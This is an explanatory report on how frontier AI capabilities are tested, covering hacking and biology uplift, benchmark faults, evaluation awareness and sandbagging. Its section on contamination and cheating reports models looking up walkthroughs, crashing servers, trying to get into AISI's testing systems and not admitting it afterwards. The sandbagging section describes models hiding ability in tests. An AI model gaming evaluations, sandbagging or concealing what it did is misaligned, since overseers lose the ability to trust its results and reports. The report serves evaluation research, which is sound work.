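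Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told his audience in April that Mythos Preview could "break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the statement, because finding serious flaws in every major operating system doesn't mean the model can combine them into a complete break-in. He thought there was a 50% chance that people had overstated its abilities. But he argued that if GPT-5.5 or AISLE's cheaper models were just as good, there was more reason to worry, since more people would have access to the same abilities. This is a good reason to improve defences quickly, but restricting one particular model would achieve little if others could do the same things.

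Anthropic did make some of its claims checkable. For flaws that it couldn't yet describe publicly without risk, it published hashes of its written descriptions. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing the document would change the code. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had written it by April. Anthropic promised to release each description within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers.

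### Fixes and later models

Anthropic also keeps a public record of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Its dashboard showed 97 patched flaws in May, 421 in early September and 629 in November. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck used Anthropic's separate ledger of individual flaws and counted only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. Garrity had already pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the ledger and the dashboard disagreed.

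The fix rate also depends on which findings are counted. Most of the 37,966 findings were candidates that no outside reviewer had checked, and Anthropic had not reported most of them to anyone who could fix them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 patches for 5,087 flaws across 680 projects, or about 12%, up from 6% in May. Neither figure includes fixes Glasswing partners make to their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, so the public can't calculate a fix rate for the whole programme.

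A low fix rate is mainly evidence of how quickly people can write fixes. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By contrast, companies working on their own code used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

The record is more informative about the quality of the findings. By November 2, outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates they had examined, which supports the claim that false positives are rare. The severity ratings look much less reliable. In April, expert contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports, but among flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. This weakens Epoch's suggestion that Mythos Preview was especially good at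 judging severity. Maintainers also don't always consider a real flaw a vulnerability. For example, curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner.

Later models have made Mythos Preview less exceptional. It scored 29% on Irregular's long hacking scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 37% in June. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored twice as high as Mythos Preview. Anthropic has meanwhile widened access to its models. It added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, and in October it opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply to use its strongest models with fewer safeguards.

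## Why a test can misjudge what a model can do

Much of the argument over Claude Mythos Preview was about the tests. Some comparisons used a weaker checkpoint, others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, and the amount of money spent on each search for flaws varied enormously. Problems like these affect most capability tests, and they can make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is.

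### Weak elicitation

Testers understate a model's ability when they fail to bring out its best performance, most simply by stopping it too early. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, in AISI's tests on its cyber ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no technical skill from the person running the model. The 59% is a relative gain. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 9.8 steps to about 16 on The Last Ones, or a little under two steps for each doubling of the budget.

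Extra tokens can't easily make up for a weaker model, though. At that rate Opus 4.6 would need nearly 70 billion tokens to finish all 32 steps, whereas Mythos Preview sometimes finished within 100 million.

According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, larger token budgets did little to help earlier models, which lost track of their work and soon stopped making progress. This began to change with models released in November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the 50 million limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, so many attackers could afford one.

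A fixed token budget makes comparisons fairer, because a newer model can't score higher just by running for longer. But it also understates what models can do, especially newer ones, which make better use of extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, put the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time by more than a third. AISI's estimate that hacking horizons double every 4.7 months therefore applies to models on a small budget.

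The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person, so a cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that extra tokens don't help everywhere. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. They recommend comparing model generations at matching token budgets across a wide range, instead of at a single budget.

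Feedback seems to explain some of this variation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models resubmit answers added 25 points when they got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. An attacker usually gets this kind of feedback, because an exploit either works or fails. Feedback is therefore realistic in a hacking test, but it would overstate a model's ability on work where nobody can check the answer.

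Developers and attackers can also train a model further, but few tests include this step. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, from July 2026, reports that the security company Armadin surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks by adding training and human expertise to its AI agents. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so it has an interest in this claim. Still, a capable group could try the same with an open-weight model, and a test of the unmodified model would give little warning of the result.

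### Saturation below 100%

A saturated test hides differences between models and understates what the best ones can do, because they have no room to score higher. A test can saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, is the best-documented case. It is a coding test, but OpenAI used it to track abilities covered by its Preparedness Framework. A model gets a description of a bug, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems. Some tests required a particular function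 name that the description didn't mention, and others checked for features it left out.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every bug as described, without guessing the hidden requirements, would score around 84%. The best models scored only about three points below that.

Faulty tasks are common in other benchmarks too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to inspect individual tasks and found critical problems in more than a quarter of them. Removing these tasks raised average scores by nearly 10% on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, and changed the ranking of models.

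Tests can also accept wrong answers, which pushes scores up. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that, for the median agent (a model with its scaffold), stricter checks rejected 17.7% of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Neighbouring agents in the top ten were at most 1.4 points apart, so the errors in the test were far larger than the gaps it was supposed to measure. The benchmark could no longer rank the agents, although individual agents still failed some problems and the ten together solved 91%.

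Dong and colleagues argue that grading a test more finely can separate models better than the usual remedy of using a harder test. In ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the top ten models were indistinguishable when a pass meant matching the median human contestant. Scoring the same attempts by their actual contest results split the models into three groups. A similar approach works for hacking, where only time and cost separated the two Astra models on Zero Energy.

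### Contamination and cheating

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions or answers in training. It makes a test overstate ability, because the model can recall a solution it could not have worked out. OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A contaminated model can therefore score above the 84% that an uncontaminated one could reach.

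Keeping tasks private prevents this but doesn't stop a model from finding a shortcut during the test. The US testing body CAISI found in its own logs that some models had looked up walkthroughs for capture-the-flag tasks online. Others had crashed a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

AISI saw similar behaviour in every model it checked. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts any action outside a task's scope or rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of five models tested. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

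Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. AISI found no clear relation between ability and attempts to cheat, but CAISI cites research in which stronger models generally cheated more often on deliberately impossible tasks. Even if stronger models don't cheat more often, they may be harder to catch.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is a poor check. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Often their reasoning didn't mention it. AISI therefore has staff review transcripts before it publishes a result, and it believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. CAISI has too many transcripts for staff to review in this way. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving AI reviewers a list of known forms of cheating for each benchmark,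 with examples of what counts as cheating.

Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this choice in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because METR then had no data for several of its few long tasks.

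The first figure could be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. The 270-hour figure is almost certainly too high. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

### Changed tests and scaffolds

Fixing a loophole makes a test better, but the new scores are no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that closing several shortcuts in CVE-Bench, a test of AI agents' hacking ability, lowered success rates. A model could therefore score lower on the new version than its predecessor did on the old one and still be the better hacker. Repairing tasks that rejected correct answers would distort the comparison in the other direction, by raising scores.

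Dong and colleagues looked at results on agent tasks in 57 system cards for leading models from seven companies. A reader could compare only about a third of those results with the same company's previous leading model. The researchers counted results as comparable only if both models were tested with the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and surrounding software.

The best solution is to rerun the older model on the new test, as AISI and Irregular did with GPT-5.6 Sol when they tested Astra. This gives a sound comparison of two generations, but comparing models over many years would require testers to keep rerunning old ones, and developers withdraw some of them.

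The choice of tasks also matters because progress is uneven across tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A new version of a suite that happened to keep more of those tasks would show less progress, even if every task in it were sound.

### Small samples

Chance can raise or lower a score, especially on cyber ranges, because testers usually run only about ten attempts. The table gives 95% intervals for the true success rates behind three results.

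| Result | Model and range | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | Early Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | Later Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 74% to 100% |

The calculation is simplest for 12 successes in 12 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 12 successes is p^12. The lower end of the interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%, so p = 0.025^(1/12), or about 74%. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would.

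The Decoder presented the rise from 3 to 6 completions between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints as part of the model's biggest gains. But with nine successes in twenty attempts overall, two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. Similarly, although the early checkpoint and GPT-5.5 had identical scores, one's true success rate could be several times the other's.

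The intervals for 3 of 10 and 12 of 12 don't overlap, but the results come from different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is much more reliable because both models attacked the same network.

Testers would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so at that rate 42 attempts would cost about $7,000 per model. This seems affordable for a government institute, at least for the comparisons that matter most. But more attempts would not show how a model performs on other networks, which testers can only learn by building more ranges.

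### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It is a problem if the model then behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked each model which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

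A model that can tell a test from real use when asked doesn't necessarily think about it unprompted, but Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some do. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in a test in up to a third of its runs. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of voicing such thoughts rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are minimums, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

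Researchers can look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning or, if they have access to its internal workings, in its activity while it processes text. Several groups have altered that activity and found that the model's safety-related behaviour changed too, which is strong evidence that awareness can affect results. Outsiders can't alter the internal activity of most leading models, so they have to rely on questions, and a question about testing may itself prompt suspicion. The choice of examples also matters, because all the judging models tended to rate text written by Claude as more like real use.

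A model's awareness that it is being tested probably distorts tests of propensity more than tests of capability. A model that detects it is being watched may behave better than usual, which would make it look safer than it is, or it may behave worse because it infers that nothing is at stake. In a capability test such as a hacking puzzle, the model will almost certainly detect that someone set the task, but this doesn't distort the result unless the model uses that information to cheat or deliberately does badly.

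### Sandbagging

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals its true ability in a test. Sandbagging would make a dangerous model look safe, so the developer might release it with too few safeguards. A model might sandbag to serve some goal of its own, but faulty training could also cause hidden underperformance by accident.

There is much less evidence of sandbagging than of evaluation awareness. Researchers have shown that models can underperform when told to, and have seen some do so strategically in artificial scenarios. This shows that models can sandbag, but not how often they do in real capability tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) thought that basic monitoring would probably catch current models. AISI's later finding that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning makes that judgment a little less reassuring.

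Taylor and colleagues studied whether testers could detect sandbagging. One team at AISI trained five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it studied the models' answers, tried different prompts and examined their internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

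The experiment was harder than most real cases in one respect, because the first team was trying to fool the second. It also involved only a few models, all built from the same open-weight model. But the false accusations are a serious practical problem, because a tester who reports sandbagging in every model that behaves oddly will soon lose credibility.

Restoring hidden ability was easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Training on a single correct example from the test brought the sandbagging models back to full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. That matters little for a capability test, since the purpose is to learn what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now, but caution that a model pursuing its own goals might be harder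 to restore than one that researchers had trained to underperform.

Another check comes from psychologists who test whether patients are exaggerating their symptoms. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses every answer will get about 25 right, and will get 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to do badly favoured certain answer positions rather than systematically avoiding the right answers, so this check could miss such models.

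### When a score is a lower bound

Testers often call a capability score a lower bound. Completing an attack without cheating shows that a model can do it under the test conditions, but a model that fails might succeed with more tokens, a better scaffold or further training. This reasoning is strongest when results are still improving at the end of the token budget, as they were when AISI tested Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens.

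Contamination, undetected cheating and tests that accept wrong answers all raise a score above a model's real ability, and generous scoring can do the same. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it received no feedback and later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks.

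A success rate from a few attempts is also an estimate and could be too high by chance. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its measured success rate is 30%, but a cautious lower bound on its true rate is 7%.

Even a valid lower bound on a model's capability applies only to the conditions of the test. For example, Mythos Preview could succeed much less often against a well-defended company than it did on AISI's early ranges, which were undefended.

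## Whether higher scores mean more real-world harm

Even a sound capability score measures only one of the conditions for real-world harm. Someone must also be willing to misuse the model, get past its safeguards, and supply whatever skills and materials it can't, and the victim's defences must fail. If any of these conditions isn't met, little damage results, so models can become much more capable without causing much more harm.

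The chain from capability to harm sometimes starts without a malicious user. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Most research on misuse, though, is about how much a model helps someone who wants to do harm.

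### Uplift and marginal risk

Researchers measure uplift by giving one group of people a model and another group only the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Ideally, they assign people to the groups at random. If the success rate is p₁ with the model and p₀ without it, they can report uplift as the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁ / p₀.

A large ratio doesn't always mean a large risk. Suppose 1,000 people attempt some kind of attack, half of them get useful help past the safeguards, and defences fail against one working attack in five. The number of successful attacks that the model adds is

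1,000 × 0.5 × (p₁ − p₀) × 0.2.

If a model raises the chance of producing a working attack from 1% to 3%, it adds an average of two successful attacks per 100 attempts. If it raises the chance from 0.001% to 0.003%, the chance also triples, but the model adds an average of only 0.002 successful attacks per 100 attempts.

Marginal risk is the expected harm from the additional attacks that AI makes possible. A trial can't measure it directly, because it doesn't show how many people would try, how often defences would fail or how much damage each success would do. Analysts have to estimate these separately, and AI can change them too. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and at larger scale. The same number of criminals could then make many more attempts.

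The comparison group also determines which risk a trial measures. If the comparison group has only the internet, the trial measures what AI adds in total. To measure the marginal risk of one new model, researchers would need a comparison group with access to existing models. That comparison makes sense for deciding on a single release, but it can hide a gradual rise. If each of five successive generations multiplies the success rate by 1.2, no single release looks alarming, yet the final rate is about 2.5 times the original.

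### Biology on paper

AISI tests models on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. Specialists with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the biology specialists, which works out to a score of roughly 61%. On questions about troubleshooting failed experiments, the models' lead was almost 90%.

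AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. For example, a 50% success rate in the internet group would imply 82% in the AI group, and a 2% rate would imply about 9%.

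In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and just ten of the novices worked on the multiple-choice and short written questions.

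The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices failed to ask for the models' best answers or didn't recognise them when they got them. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate what a user would achieve with it, even on written tasks. Safeguards were much less of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused.

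Older studies found much less uplift. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild improvement in planning a biological threat, too small to distinguish from chance. RAND, a US research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. The studies' designs differ too much to establish a trend, but better models probably explain at least some of the change.

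### A trial in a real laboratory

Making a virus takes laboratory work, and a person can understand a protocol without being able to carry it out. Hands-on studies are rare because they are slow and expensive. Most have been small pilots, such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular peptide.

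*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for four hours each weekday. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

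Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The models available included OpenAI's o3, which, according to METR (2026), had outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score gave almost no indication of whether a novice using the model could finish the work.

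The secondary results are more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

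After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is evidence against a very large effect. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the trial can't confirm it.

The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few completions, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

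The trial's design also limits what it can show about an attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous process, all of which would make the real task harder. But they also couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, as a determined attacker could. They were new to using AI for laboratory work, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of what they were doing. Someone with laboratory training might gain more from AI, because they could ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

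### Clumsy hands or bad advice

How long the trial's result will hold depends on why AI helped so little. A common explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only through practice. Better models would do little to supply it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests watching someone do the work was more useful than reading about it.

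In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* After analysing the participants' conversations with the models, they found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The earlier models' errors fit what Hong and colleagues had seen during the trial, where people with AI ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

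Both explanations are probably partly true. Wrong advice can account for much of the failure at assembling DNA, which depends on analysing sequences. It is a less convincing explanation for the failure at producing the virus, which also requires careful handling of living cells. As models improve, wrong advice should diminish faster than the difficulty of handling cells. The trial is therefore good evidence about models from mid-2025 but weak evidence about those available now.

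AISI has a higher opinion of what novices can do. It reports from internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But that link may exist because motivated people both use the model more and work harder. In the Massachusetts trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

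Trials also take longer than developers take to release stronger models. The Massachusetts trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February, by which time stronger models had been released. Testing a model before release would help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that did this, comparing an unreleased model against internet access in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons domains. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable teams of non-specialists, which helps explain why such studies are uncommon.

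### Hacking with an assistant

The main hacking trial also found little uplift, even though capability scores should be a better guide to harm in hacking than in biology. Hacking needs no laboratory, and a model with the right tools can carry out an attack itself.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that AISI commissioned from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. In the study, 157 people attempted three attacks from start to finish, and half of the participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, completion rates were higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills, but the estimated differences were generally not statistically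 significant.

AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through some mix of basic skills and motivation. If they are right, these models might mainly increase the number of people who try. Safeguards also had some effect, since half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests.

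This trial became outdated even faster than the biology one. Its participants used AI as an assistant, and their own skill still limited the results. The Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy network with no human help. A criminal who can hand the whole job to a model needs only access to the model and a target, not uplift in the sense that RAND measured.

### Vulnerabilities, exploitation and attacks in 2026

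If more capable models were causing more harm, it should show up in records of real attacks. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

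The share of vulnerabilities that are exploited has stayed at 1.4%, but the total has grown. That share of 100,000 is 1,400 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled if the two years' figures are comparable. Defenders using AI have found many flaws that attackers might never have noticed, which alone should have lowered the share. It didn't fall, which suggests that attackers have kept up.

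The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure the number of victims, because attackers might use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against a single target. They also don't always need a software flaw, since a stolen password often works just as well. In late September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, with no comparable rise in attacks.

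By November that had begun to change. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security professionals had built to test defences and that lets a model run an attack. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent one, Artex, in an October incident that compromised the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

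These attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. It still calls the frameworks an uplift in capability, because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The noise may exaggerate the rise a little, since defenders can recognise these attacks as AI-assisted more easily than quieter ones.

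Many of the attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open-weight models or buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. These attacks are therefore weak evidence of what the very best models add. They do show that a model can be useful to criminals without a record score on AISI's hardest range, and that safeguards on the leading products don't stop attackers who use other models.

On December 1, 2026, after AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC went further in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet government security standards. The NCSC also told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from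 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and suggested patching internet-facing systems within hours.

The NCSC cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and it expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks. No defenders were watching Zero Energy. The NCSC based its judgement of what AI can do largely on one simulated network, whereas its November warning was about real attacks.

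### Overstated danger or delayed harm

Measured ability has risen much faster than visible harm, and there are two possible explanations. The tests may overstate the danger because they leave out the hardest parts of an attack. Or the tests may be roughly right, and harm lags because attackers need time to get the models, build tools around them and learn to use them.

The trials give good support to the first explanation. In both the laboratory and the RAND study, people with strong models mostly failed at whole tasks, although the same generation of models did very well on written questions and short puzzles. The NCSC's description of attackers exploiting old weaknesses also supports it. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the threat is growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". A test of whether a model can discover a new kind of exploit doesn't measure what most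 current attackers use AI for.

For hacking, however, delayed harm now looks like the better explanation. Attacks did not rise along with patches over the summer, but AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn, once attackers had frameworks that could use cheap models. The delay may be fairly predictable. KBY Technologies, citing AISI's evidence, reports that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and that the NCSC therefore expects models with abilities like Astra's to be openly available during 2027. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

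AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it. Safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this buffer even if they can't stop every misuse, but the buffer protects people only if defenders use the time. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Fixes for the flaws that Anthropic's models found have been slow, which is another reason to doubt that the buffer will be long enough.

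In biology, real-world events are not yet enough to decide between the two explanations, because serious attacks are so rare that a few years without one provide almost no evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given year were 5% without AI and 10% with it. The chance of three years passing without an attack would then be 86% without AI and 73% with it, so even if AI doubled the risk, there would probably be no attack in that time.

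Repeating the Massachusetts trial with current models and more participants would be far more informative. If the AI group received accurate advice and still finished no more often than the internet group, that would be strong evidence that written tests overstate the danger from novices. If the AI group finished several times as often, the 2025 result would seem to apply only to early models, and it would be very hard to defend waiting for an attack to confirm the risk.

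## Who runs the tests, with what access and what safety

Most of the results so far come from the companies that built the models, or from outsiders who needed a company's permission to run the test properly. A developer stands to gain or lose from the result, but it also knows its own model best. It can see the training data, make as many attempts as it likes, and train the model further to bring out abilities that prompting misses.

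A low score lets a developer release a model sooner and with fewer safeguards. The developer can get one without falsifying anything, by giving up on elicitation early or by reporting only the results with safeguards switched on, which hides what a jailbroken model could do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites such selective reporting as a reason to let outsiders see a company's full test records.

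A developer can also benefit from a high score, which advertises the model and supports strict rules that a rich company can afford more easily than a small rival can. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach to AI after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. AISI and Epoch AI both found a real jump in hacking ability, so Anthropic did not necessarily exaggerate. But officials who act on an announcement before anyone else has tested the model are relying on the company that sells it. Because developers have reasons to want high scores as well as low ones, nobody can correct for these incentives by adjusting every developer's figures in the same direction.

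Outside testers have less at stake, but they still face pressure. A private firm wants the next contract, and an institute that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. AISI argued in October 2024 that a state body can bring national security information into its tests, an advantage that other testers can't easily match.

### Three levels of access

How much outside testers can conclude depends on the access the developer gives them. Charnock and colleagues divide access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine the first two into three access levels (AL).

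| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with safeguards off | Brief summaries, such as topics left out of the training data | Minor updates and low-risk models |
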